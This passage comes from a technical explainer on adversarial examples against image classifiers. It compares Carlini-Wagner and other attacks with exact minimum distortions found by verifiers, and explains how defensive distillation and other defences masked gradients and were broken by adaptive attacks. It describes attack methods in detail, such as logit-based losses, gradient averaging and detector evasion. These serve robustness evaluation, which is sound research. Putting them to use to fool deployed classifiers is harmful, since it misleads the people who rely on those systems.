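With $a = 0$, the first and third constraints force $y$ to be zero. With $a = 1$, the second and fourth force $y$ to equal $z$. A standard solver can then minimise the distance directly, though L2 distance requires a solver that can handle quadratic objectives.

### Why the cost grows so fast

Each ReLU that could be either on or off doubles the number of possible combinations of states, so a network with 72 of them has up to $2^{72}$ combinations, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

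Solvers can rule out most combinations without checking them one by one. In the one-pixel example, a distance limit of 0.04 keeps the pixel between 0.46 and 0.54, so the ReLU is always off and the solver has only one case to check. Such a ReLU is called stable. A larger limit leaves fewer ReLUs stable, which makes robustness harder to prove.

There is probably no fast way to find the smallest adversarial perturbation for every network. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers. Their proof builds a network that computes a logical formula, so that attacking the network amounts to finding inputs that make the formula true. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly. However, the proof concerns the worst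 case, and trained networks can be much easier to check.

Verification time depends heavily on how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues tested two convolutional networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs, at an L-infinity limit of 0.1. One used certified training, which optimises a provable bound on the network's worst-case loss. It averaged 121 unstable ReLUs and 3.5 seconds of verification per image, compared with 546 unstable ReLUs and 136 seconds for the other network, which was trained on adversarial examples.

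The solver's speed also depends on how tight the bounds $l$ and $u$ are. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced them with a single symmetric bound, the average time on the easier network rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack against the true minimum

Carlini and colleagues took 10 MNIST test images and tried to turn each into all nine other digits, which gave 90 runs for each distance. Their undefended network was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 24 units, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. Reluplex often ran out of time:

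| Distance | Runs | Carlini-Wagner | Closest example after verification | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 38 that finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| L-infinity | All 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
| L1 | 6 that finished | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| L1 | All 90 | 7.55 | 7.49 | 3.3% |

The mean gap averages the percentage gaps of the individual runs, so it differs from the gap between the two average distances. Only the finished runs give true minima, and even those are accurate to within 0.001, or about 3% of 0.038. For the other runs, the table uses the closest example Reluplex had found when time ran out. The lower gap over all 90 runs therefore does not mean the attack did better on the harder runs.

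The L-infinity averages imply that the 52 unfinished runs had an average attack distance of about 0.078, almost twice that of the finished runs, so the 11.6% gap was measured mainly on targets close to the original image. Only six L1 runs finished, which Carlini and colleagues acknowledge is too few to support any conclusion.

Some results were much worse than the average. In many cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance, so the attack's distance was about 43% or 67% too large.

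Carlini and colleagues traced these failures to local minima, as in the one-pixel example. Gradient descent reached the closest adversarial example when they first moved the original image a small step towards it and then restarted the search. Random steps did not help much, presumably because a random direction among 784 pixels rarely points towards that example. Carlini and Wagner had reported a 12% improvement from random starting points, but on a different network.

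When the attack missed the minimum by a wide margin for one target class, it often did so for other targets on the same image. The clearest case was the digit 9 on a copy of the network trained on adversarial examples, where the true minima were 21% to 47% below the attack's distances. For most targets, gradient descent had started by moving away from the closest adversarial example. The 90 runs are therefore not independent, and ten images may give a poor estimate of how often the attack fails.

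The 11.6% is hard to apply to the benchmark. The reference classifier has 50,960 ReLUs, about 700 times as many as this network. It is also much harder to fool. For a random target, the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack needed an average distortion of 0.16 on it, compared with 0.063 over all 90 runs here. Carlini and colleagues also adapted an attack designed for L2 to the other two distances, so their experiment does not measure the L2 attack that most later papers use.

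### Adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed

Tjeng and colleagues could test larger networks because their solver was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding minimum distortions. In their main experiments, they fixed an L-infinity limit and checked all 10,000 MNIST test images, allowing the solver up to 1,200 seconds per image. They compared the results with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps within the limit.

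The table covers four copies of the small convolutional network, each given certified training for the perturbation limit shown. The solver determined whether each image was vulnerable within that limit. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that the attack missed, among those the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Limit | Error on unaltered images | Error under the attack | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed |
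|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At the largest limit, the attack missed 976 images, mostly ones whose closest adversarial example lay just inside the limit. Few starting points lead the attack to an adversarial example in such cases. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could therefore appear robust if training pushed adversarial examples out to just below the tested limit.

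These results do not show how well the Carlini-Wagner attack would have done. The analysis of the misses also ran the gradient attack from only one random starting point per image. With more starts, the attack would probably have found some of the examples it missed.

With a limit of 0.1, the solver also settled every image on a fully connected network with 400 ReLUs, trained on adversarial examples. At the same limit, it left one image in 10,000 undecided on a convolutional network with 48,064 ReLUs and certified training, and 16% undecided on a network with only 500 ReLUs and a different kind of certified training.

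### Later comparisons with exact distances

Marro and Lombardi repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They used Tjeng and colleagues' solver to find exact L-infinity distances for 2,241 MNIST images on nine small networks. The networks covered three architectures, each trained normally and with two methods meant to improve robustness. They compared the results of seven untargeted attacks with these exact distances.

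| Attack | Average excess over the true minimum |
|---|---|
| Iterated gradient sign | 10.9% |
| Projected gradient descent | 11.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% |
| Brendel and Bethge | 18.5% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% |
| Fast gradient sign | 44.4% |
| Uniform noise | 414% |
| Closest example from all seven | 4.1% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack came third here, in a version that Marro and Lombardi wrote themselves. On CIFAR-10 its excess was 10.7%, and DeepFool was the best single attack at 6.1%. DeepFool had been one of the weaker attacks on MNIST, so even a ranking against exact distances may not hold on another dataset.

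Combining attacks helped because they failed on different images. The attack by Brendel and Bethge was fourth best on its own, but removing it from the pool raised the excess from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other attack did. An attack that fails on different images from the rest can therefore improve a pool more than a more accurate one that fails on the same images.

On the normally trained networks, the pool's excess was lower, between 1.5% and 4.5%. These networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and the best classified only 96% of test images correctly. Marro and Lombardi left out about 12% of the MNIST cases because the solver failed to find an exact distance for them. As in the 2017 experiment, the averages may therefore favour easier cases. The whole process took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

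Marro and Lombardi released the exact and approximate results as a dataset called UG100. Anyone with a new L-infinity attack can run it on the same images and networks and measure how far its perturbations are from the true minimum without repeating the exact computation.

There is less evidence for L2. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduced GeoCert, which finds exact L2 distances. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is linear within each one. GeoCert starts in the region that contains the original image and works outwards, always crossing the nearest boundary it has not yet crossed. When the nearest one is a boundary between classes, the distance to it is the minimum L2 distance needed to change the classification. If GeoCert stops early, the distance it has covered is still a lower bound on that minimum.

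Jordan and colleagues report that GeoCert's average L2 distortion was 31.6% below that of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, so the attack's average was about 46% too large. This is the most direct evidence about the L2 attack, but it should not count for much because the figure accompanies a set of sample digits, and a short or badly tuned run could account for part of the gap. The networks they solved fully had 40 and 70 hidden units and only had to tell 1s from 7s.

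### Whether a verifier can solve the reference classifier

No one appears to have published exact L2 distances for the reference classifier, and the available results suggest that current methods could not compute them in a reasonable time.

Size alone does not rule it out. The convolutional network that Tjeng and colleagues almost completely verified had nearly as many ReLUs as the reference classifier and the same numbers of convolutional filters. But its training had left only about 312 of its 48,064 ReLUs unstable on an average image. The reference classifier has ordinary training, which makes verification much harder. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, gave the same solver up to an hour per image on a normally trained MNIST network with just 200 hidden units:

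| L-infinity limit | Images left undecided |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3% |
| 0.03 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 41% |

On the reference classifier, the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack needs an average distortion of 0.13 even for the easiest target. If the true minima are close to this, proving them would require verifying a network 250 times as large, at a distortion more than twice the largest limit in this table.

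L2 distance adds difficulties because the average attack distance of 1.36 is large enough to change any one pixel from blank to full ink. Bounds that treat each pixel separately therefore cannot narrow any pixel's range, and few ReLUs would be stable. Jordan and colleagues also tried a two-class network with 60 hidden units, and neither GeoCert nor mixed integer programming finished within five minutes per image.

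Newer verifiers are faster, but most of them don't search for the smallest perturbation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked α,β-CROWN first of seven tools. α,β-CROWN calculates linear bounds on the network's outputs and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. In the competition's robustness tasks, each pixel can vary within a set range, which is an L-infinity limit, and a tool only has to determine whether any perturbation within that limit changes the classification.

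The competition also shows that verifiers can make mistakes. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong result and award 10 for a correct one, but they generally do not know the right answers in advance. If tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed adversarial example only after running it through the network. There is no such simple test for a claim that none exists, so the reliability of an exact distance depends on the verifier.

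*FocusBranch* (2026) presents a method for another distance, L0, which is difficult because an attacker could change so many different sets of pixels. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack needs to change 8.5 pixels on average for the easiest target, and there are about $3 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose 8 pixels out of 784. *FocusBranch* divides these sets into groups and calculates a bound for each group without listing every set in it.

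Retraining the reference network with a certified method would make it easier to verify. But the exact distances would then be for a different, probably more robust network, so they would not measure how far existing attacks are from the smallest possible perturbation on the usual network.

### What to do without an exact answer

A provable lower bound is much cheaper than an exact distance. One common method replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines above and below it, which gives a linear function that is never larger than the true logit gap. If this function has coefficients $A$ and constant $c$, the gap at any image within L2 distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x_0$ is at least

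$$A x_0 + c - \epsilon\,\|A\|_2$$

This is the L2 case of a formula in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026), which covers other distances by measuring the length of $A$ differently. If the bound is positive, no adversarial example exists within $\epsilon$. For the earlier two-pixel example, with a gap of $1 - 2a - b$ and an initial value of 0.2, the bound is $0.2 - \epsilon\sqrt{5}$. It stays positive up to $\epsilon = 0.089$, which is the exact minimum perturbation because the example contains no ReLUs.

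In a real network, each unstable ReLU makes the bound looser. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 processor-years to compute the best bounds that this type of method can give. For ten MNIST images, on networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the L-infinity distances found by projected gradient descent were still 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds. If the gap were similar on the reference classifier, an attack distance of 0.13 would put the smallest perturbation between 0.087 and 0.13 at best, and between 0.026 and 0.13 at worst. Even the narrower range is too wide to judge whether an attack is within 10% of the minimum.

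The practical alternative is to keep the closest adversarial example that any of several attacks finds for each image. On the reference architecture, Rony and colleagues found that this gave a mean L2 distance only about 1% lower than a long Carlini-Wagner run. The attacks they combined all follow gradients and may have missed the same closer examples, so the small improvement does not show that the result is within a few percent of the true minimum.

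Subtracting the 4.1% excess that Marro and Lombardi found is also unsafe, because that figure comes from different attacks, a different distance metric and much smaller networks. An experimenter should report the smallest distance found as an upper bound, name the attacks that produced it, and publish the adversarial examples so that others can try to find closer ones.

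## Testing a defended classifier

A defence can increase the distortion that an attack needs by moving the closest adversarial examples further from the original images, which makes the classifier more robust. It can also leave those examples where they are and make the attack worse at finding them, often by making the gradients useless, which is known as gradient masking. The measured distance increases in both cases, so someone who runs only one attack cannot tell which has happened.

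### How defensive distillation hid adversarial examples

Carlini and Wagner set out to test defensive distillation, which turned out to be a case of gradient masking. The defence trains a teacher network with its logits divided by a temperature $T$, keeps the teacher's probabilities for the training images as soft labels, trains a second network on those labels at the same temperature, and classifies new images with the second network at a temperature of 1.

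Older attacks failed because the temperature changes in the last step. During training, the network has to give the correct class a probability close to 1 even though dividing by $T$ shrinks its logits, so it learns to produce logits about $T$ times as large. At a temperature of 1, the logits keep their full size. Carlini and Wagner found that the mean L1 norm of the logits was 5.8 on an ordinary MNIST network and 482 on one distilled at a temperature of 100.

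If the correct class leads one other class by 5 logits, softmax gives the other class a probability of about 0.7%. If distillation raises the lead to 500, the probability falls to about $10^{-217}$. The 32-bit numbers that most networks use cannot represent a positive value below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The gradient of the probability also becomes zero, so an attack that relies on it cannot determine how to change the image.

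According to Carlini and Wagner, gradients that rounded to zero stopped L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues had used to test their defence. The cross-entropy of a target class has a usable gradient even for very large logits, but a program that computes the probability first rounds it to zero and loses the gradient. L-BFGS worked again once Carlini and Wagner gave it a loss based on logits. Dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax also fixes the problem. It never changes which logit is largest, so every adversarial example remains adversarial.

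Two other failures are harder to explain. The original version of JSMA uses logits, so its gradients do not vanish, but it weights changes to all logits equally. It will not select a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises the logit of a class with no chance of being predicted by 15. Carlini and Wagner think larger logits make this worse. However, multiplying every logit by the same number would not change which pixels JSMA selects, so the distilled network must also differ in some other way. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why.

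### What the stronger attacks found

The three Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on every image they tried. The table gives the average distortions for a random target class.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This fairly describes their MNIST results, where the L2 distortion rose by 25%. On CIFAR-10, the L2 distortion rose by 82% and the L-infinity distortion rose by 77% to 0.023, although they say their L-infinity attack performs about equally well on the distilled and undistilled networks. The changes to the images are still very small, since 0.023 is about six intensity levels out of 255. The averages do not show whether distillation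 moved the adversarial examples farther from the original images or made the search for them somewhat less accurate.

Testing the defence at different temperatures gives stronger evidence against it. In the original work on distillation, the success rate of JSMA on MNIST fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and about 0.5% at 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same decline when they ran JSMA. They then ran their L2 attack on networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of only −0.05 between the temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example. Raising the temperature had made JSMA less effective without making the network more robust. The 25% increase on MNIST therefore probably has another cause, such as the soft labels or ordinary variation between trained copies.

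### The transfer test

An attacker can attack a defended network without using its gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an image made to fool one network also fools another. The attacker can therefore run the attack on an undefended network and submit the resulting images to the defended one.

Ordinary minimum-norm examples are too fragile for this test, so the attacker raises the confidence constant $\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training images, and raised $\kappa$ from 0 to 40. The share of examples that transferred from one network to the other rose steadily to nearly 100% at a $\kappa$ of about 20. When the receiving network was distilled, the share reached 100% at a $\kappa$ of 40.

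Distillation therefore made transfer harder but did not prevent it. Carlini and Wagner recommend the test for every defence, including those that block gradients completely. A larger $\kappa$ also increases the distortion, so the experimenter should count only the transferred examples within the defence's stated distance limit.

The guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises testing whether adversarial examples transfer to a defended network by making them on a network as similar to it as possible. The same network without its defence is a good start, and examples that fool several networks at once transfer better.

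A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. If a defence claims a robust accuracy of 40%, a transfer attack that fools it on half the images does not contradict the claim. Two networks with the same architecture can also develop very different internal representations if training starts from different random weights.

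### Why a good attack on one network may be poor on another

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack had exposed distillation, but it can also overestimate the robustness of a defended network. The clearest example on MNIST involves adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made for its current weights. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, look for weights $\theta$ that give a low loss even on the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

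$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} J(x+\delta, y, \theta)\right]$$

Projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum. For MNIST, Madry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.3. Their network remained more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried.

Rony and colleagues used L2 attacks to test the Madry network, an ordinary network, and one they had trained on examples from their own attack, DDN. At every training step, they ran DDN for 100 iterations, limited the perturbation to an L2 distance of 2.4, and trained on the result. The DDN-trained network classified 99.01% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 98.53% for the Madry network. The table gives mean L2 distances for untargeted attacks on the first 1,000 test images, with success rates below 100% in brackets.

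| Attack | Ordinary network | Madry network | DDN-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 1.396 | 2.081 | 2.518 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424 | 1.844 (99.6%) | 2.487 |
| DeepFool, 100 steps | 1.969 (75.4%) | 4.959 (91.6%) | 3.945 (94.3%) |
| Closest example from any attack | 1.378 | 1.692 | 2.450 |
| Excess of Carlini-Wagner over the closest | 1.3% | 23% | 2.8% |

On the ordinary network, the long Carlini-Wagner run was almost as good as the combined result of all three attacks. On the Madry network, with the same budget, its mean distance was 23% larger than the combined result. The medians differ by only 15%, so the attack did especially badly on a minority of images. DDN was better on average but still 9% above the combined result, so each attack found close examples that the others missed.

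The Madry network needed 49% more distortion than the ordinary one when measured by Carlini-Wagner alone, but 23% more when measured by the closest adversarial example from any attack.Running only Carlini-Wagner, with settings that had worked well on an undefended network, would have doubled the defence's apparent benefit.

Adversarial training weakened the attack less on the DDN-trained network, where the excess was only 2.8%. That network's result is also better supported, because two attacks it was not trained on gave similar or larger distances. But all three attacks use gradients, so they could share a weakness.

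### A defence that held

Better attacks reduced the apparent benefit of adversarial training, but a proof confirmed that such training can increase robustness. Carlini, Katz and colleagues trained a second copy of their small MNIST network with Madry and colleagues' method and used a verifier to find the smallest L-infinity distortions for both copies. The verifier finished on both copies for 35 of the 90 combinations of image and target class.

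| Network | Carlini-Wagner | Smallest distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.18 | 0.165 |

The smallest distortion rose by a factor of 4.2. Carlini-Wagner distances alone would have given a factor of 4.3, so the attack was about equally accurate on both networks.

Although adversarial training increased robustness overall, it reduced the distance to the closest adversarial example in seven of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average. The experiment used only ten images and a network with 72 hidden units. It shows that this type of training can produce real robustness to L-infinity perturbations, but it does not measure the gain on the larger Madry network or under another distance metric.

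### Robustness under one distance but not another

Carlini and Wagner advise checking L2 first, which assumes that a defence that stops their L2 attack will also stop their L0 and L∞ attacks. This is true of the L0 attack if the L2 attack finds no adversarial example at any distance. But a defence usually only increases the distance needed to find one, and then the advice is unsafe.

Robustness under L2 distance guarantees only limited robustness under other distances. Suppose that a network has no adversarial example within an L2 distance of 1.5. Changing all 784 pixels by at most $a$ gives an L2 distance of at most $28a$, and changing $k$ pixels gives at most $\sqrt{k}$. The network is therefore certain to resist L-infinity changes smaller than $1.5/28$, or about 0.054, and any change to one or two pixels. The L2 result does not guarantee that it resists larger L-infinity changes or changes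 to more pixels.

An L-infinity guarantee is just as weak under the other distance measures. A network that resists every L-infinity change up to 0.3 is guaranteed to resist L2 changes only up to 0.3, because a larger change to a single pixel exceeds the L-infinity limit. It is not guaranteed to resist any L0 change, since an attacker can change a single pixel by as much as 1.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues tested this second direction on the Madry network. They report that its closest L2 and L0 adversarial examples were about as close as those of undefended networks, whereas Rony and colleagues found an L2 gain of 23%. Different attacks may explain the disagreement, because Schott and colleagues also used several that need no gradients, including the Boundary Attack and their new Pointwise Attack. The Pointwise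 Attack adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores pixels one by one for as long as the image stays misclassified.

They also found that the Madry network did not do much better than rounding every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding at 0.5 removes nearly any change of 0.3. Suppose an attacker can fool such a classifier by flipping nine blank pixels. Each must change by just over 0.5, so the L-infinity distance is about 0.5 and the L2 distance is about $\sqrt{9 \times 0.25} = 1.5$. The Carlini-Wagner attacks on the reference classifier needed 0.13 under L-infinity and 1.36 under L2 for the easiest target. Rounding could therefore make a classifier look almost four times as robust under L-infinity but hardly more robust under L2.

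In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) generated adversarial examples against three undefended networks together and tested whether they transferred to the Madry network. They did not apply the L-infinity limit of 0.3 used in that network's public contest. They compared the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack with EAD, the variant that adds an L1 penalty. The table gives untargeted results on 1,000 random test images, with distances averaged over successful attacks.

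| $\kappa$ | Carlini-Wagner: success | L2 | L-infinity | EAD: success | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.70 | 0.42 | 39.9% | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 71.3% | 3.70 | 0.76 | 94.5% | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 99.1% | 5.60 | 0.94 | 99.6% | 5.84 | 1.00 |

EAD succeeded more often at every confidence level, with the clearest advantage at the lowest, although its perturbations were also larger in L2 distance. Every average L-infinity distance is above 0.3. The claim made for the Madry network covered only changes up to 0.3, so these examples do not refute it, but it leaves out many perturbations that Sharma and Chen considered visually slight. A large $\kappa$ also produces large distortions. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9, so a distortion of 5.6 is a large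 part of the distance to a different digit.

Training with a larger limit did not solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with an $\epsilon$ of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35%, even on unaltered images. That is exactly the share of 1s in the test set, so the network was probably classifying every image as a 1.

Neither study tests Carlini and Wagner's statement directly, because the Madry network was trained against L-infinity perturbations, not L2 ones. But the two studies and the geometry together are reason enough to test a defence under every distance for which its designers claim robustness.

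### Other forms of gradient masking

Distillation was an early example of a common problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full access, without offering a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that the defence's own design causes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three types:

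- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step such as rounding, or because its calculations are numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from one calculation to the next because the defence randomly changes the image or the network.
- **Exploding and vanishing gradients** often occur when a defence runs a network many times in a row and feeds each output into the next run.

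Each type needs a change to the attack. For a rounding step, the attacker can keep the rounding when computing the label but pretend that it leaves the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation, works because the rounded image is close to the original. For a defence that makes random choices, the attacker draws $n$ of them, $r_1$ to $r_n$, and follows the average gradient:

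$$\frac{\nabla_x f_{r_1}(x) + \dots + \nabla_x f_{r_n}(x)}{n}$$

An unmodified Carlini-Wagner attack uses a loss on the logits, which avoids the rounding of probabilities that kept earlier attacks from finding adversarial examples in distilled networks. It still needs the gradient of the logits to point toward a misclassified image.

Some results are warning signs of gradient masking: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, random noise finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, an attack without gradients does better than one with full access to the model, or an attack with no distance limit fails to reach 100% success. The guide by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommends checking for all of these, image by image where possible, since an average can hide a few images on which only the weaker attack succeeds.

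A defence can pass such checks and still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise inside the network. They argue that five common signs of obfuscated gradients, which researchers had begun to treat as a sufficient test, do not cover every case. Any of these signs is still a good reason to distrust a result.

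### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence being tested. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues consider a test without one to be of very limited use. Existing attacks and their default settings suit the networks they were developed on, and a new defence may accidentally break an attack's assumptions. Carlini and colleagues recommend the Carlini-Wagner attack for L2, EAD for L1 and projected gradient descent for L-infinity, but only as starting points.

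According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of each below its published figure. They had chosen the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not show how often defences fail in general, but it does show that a test can include an adaptive attack and still be too weak.

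The unmodified Carlini-Wagner L0 attack was enough to break one defence, which compressed each MNIST image with a Fourier-type transform before classifying it. Its designers reported more than 75% accuracy when an attacker could change 55 pixels, but they had made their adversarial examples on the classifier alone and added the compression afterwards. Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on the compression and the classifier together and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels. They compare this with about 15 for an undefended network, but the comparison is loose because their attack was untargeted and the original figure of about that size is an average for random targets. The Carlini-Wagner average for the easiest target is 8.5, so the compression may have helped a little, but 14.8 is still far below 55.

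The k-winners-take-all defence replaces ReLU with a function that keeps only the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then alter which values are kept, so the logits jump and each gradient is valid only in a very small region. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each step to find the overall slope. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a reported 50% to 0.16%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves by itself.

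Minimum-norm attacks are especially easy to catch if the defence looks for suspicious images. One detector added random noise to each image and checked whether the logits shifted. Carlini-Wagner examples lie so close to a boundary that noise easily changes their label, while examples from projected gradient descent are unusually confident, and the detector could flag both. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and looked for a perturbed image with the same logits:

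$$\text{minimise } \|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The detector's designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. It caught 10% to 17% of the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues, depending on its settings, and it caught none after they also averaged the objective over the noise.

Another defence, which trained the network with a new loss, resembled distillation in producing large gaps between logits. The largest tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant, which had worked against distillation, lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. The network assigned each image to the nearest of ten fixed points, one for each class, so Tramèr and colleagues minimised the distance to each wrong point in turn. This lowered accuracy to below 0.5%, so an experimenter who had tried only the method that worked on distillation would have missed most of the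 weakness.

Better attacks did not reduce every defence's robust accuracy to near zero. One defence used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class, and its robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Running the attacks with more steps and more random starting points lowered these figures by only about one more percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could reduce them much further, but this has not been proved, so 11% and 37% are still upper bounds on robust accuracy.

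### Current practice

The large comparisons of 2025 and 2026 still rely on fixed sets of attacks. RobustBench ranks defences with AutoAttack, and Scionis and colleagues used a common pool of minimum-norm attacks. A fixed set applies the same test to every network, which is necessary for ranking them. But Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence requires its own loss and settings.

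AttackBench gives some idea of how much worse a standard attack can perform on a defended network. Under its limit of 2,000 queries, the best version of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack scored 96% on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 79% on one with obfuscated gradients.

A long Carlini-Wagner run and a standard set of attacks are therefore a sensible first test of a new MNIST defence. If they break the defence, no further work is necessary. If they fail, the designers still have to find out why, attack the complete defence with a loss written for it, and publish the code and trained weights so that others can try to break it. Few outsiders will try. In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues estimated that only one paper retested earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

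## What MNIST results say about larger models and real attackers

If a defence of the MNIST classifier has survived every attack that its designers and others could devise, the designers may hope that it will also protect networks that classify photographs and stop people who try to fool classifiers for gain. Whether it protects those networks depends on how much MNIST resembles other image datasets, and whether it stops real attackers depends on whether they make small changes to images at all.

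### Why digits take so much distortion

For the easiest target class, the original L2 attack needed an average distortion of 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. Adjusting for image size increases the ratio between these distortions, because a CIFAR-10 image has more values to change. If every one of $n$ values changes by one intensity level out of 255, the L2 distance is $\sqrt{n}/255$. The table compares this distance with the attack's average distortion on each dataset.

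| Dataset | Values per image | Attack's L2 distortion | L2 distance if every value changes by one level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.36 | 0.11 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 0.32 | 2.03 | 0.16 |

Fooling the MNIST classifier takes about as much L2 distortion as changing every pixel by 12 brightness levels. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the equivalent change is less than one level per pixel. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made the ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change nobody could see.

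Carlini and Wagner warn that results on different models are not directly comparable. These three rows differ in network, accuracy and number of classes as well as in the images, so the exact ratios mean little. But when Rony and colleagues attacked a wide residual network, a larger and more modern design, the average distortion on CIFAR-10 was still only 0.134, so the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 does not come from one weak CIFAR-10 network.

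Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, suggest that CIFAR-10 classifiers are easier to fool than MNIST classifiers because CIFAR-10 images are harder to classify. The larger number of values in each CIFAR-10 image probably matters too, since an attacker can make tiny changes to more of them and the effects add up.

### How rounding the pixels can look like a defence

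Rounding every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 removes most changes of up to 0.3, because few pixels are grey. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that more than 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. An attacker who can shift each pixel by at most 0.3 can change the rounded value of only that 6%, or about 47 of the 784 pixels.

An ordinary network with this rounding step had an error rate of at most 11.4% under an iterated gradient sign attack with a limit of 0.3, close to that of the adversarially trained Madry network. Rounding also blocks gradients, so a better attack might cause more errors, but no attack within the limit can flip more pixels.

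Adversarial training can produce the same effect without an explicit rounding step. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) cites evidence that robust MNIST networks learn filters that threshold the pixels. Networks with these filters built in reached good robust accuracy with far fewer training images.

This shortcut doesn't work on photographs, because much of their detail is in the middle tones. That may partly explain why the Madry training method did much worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST in the TRADES tests, even though the limit on pixel changes was far smaller.

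The protection does not even extend to other changes to the digits. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* rotated each digit by 20 degrees and then ran the same attack. The rounding network and the Madry network both fell to 65% accuracy, although rotation alone fooled them on fewer than 5% of the digits. When five random pixels in each image were also flipped, both networks fell below 50%.

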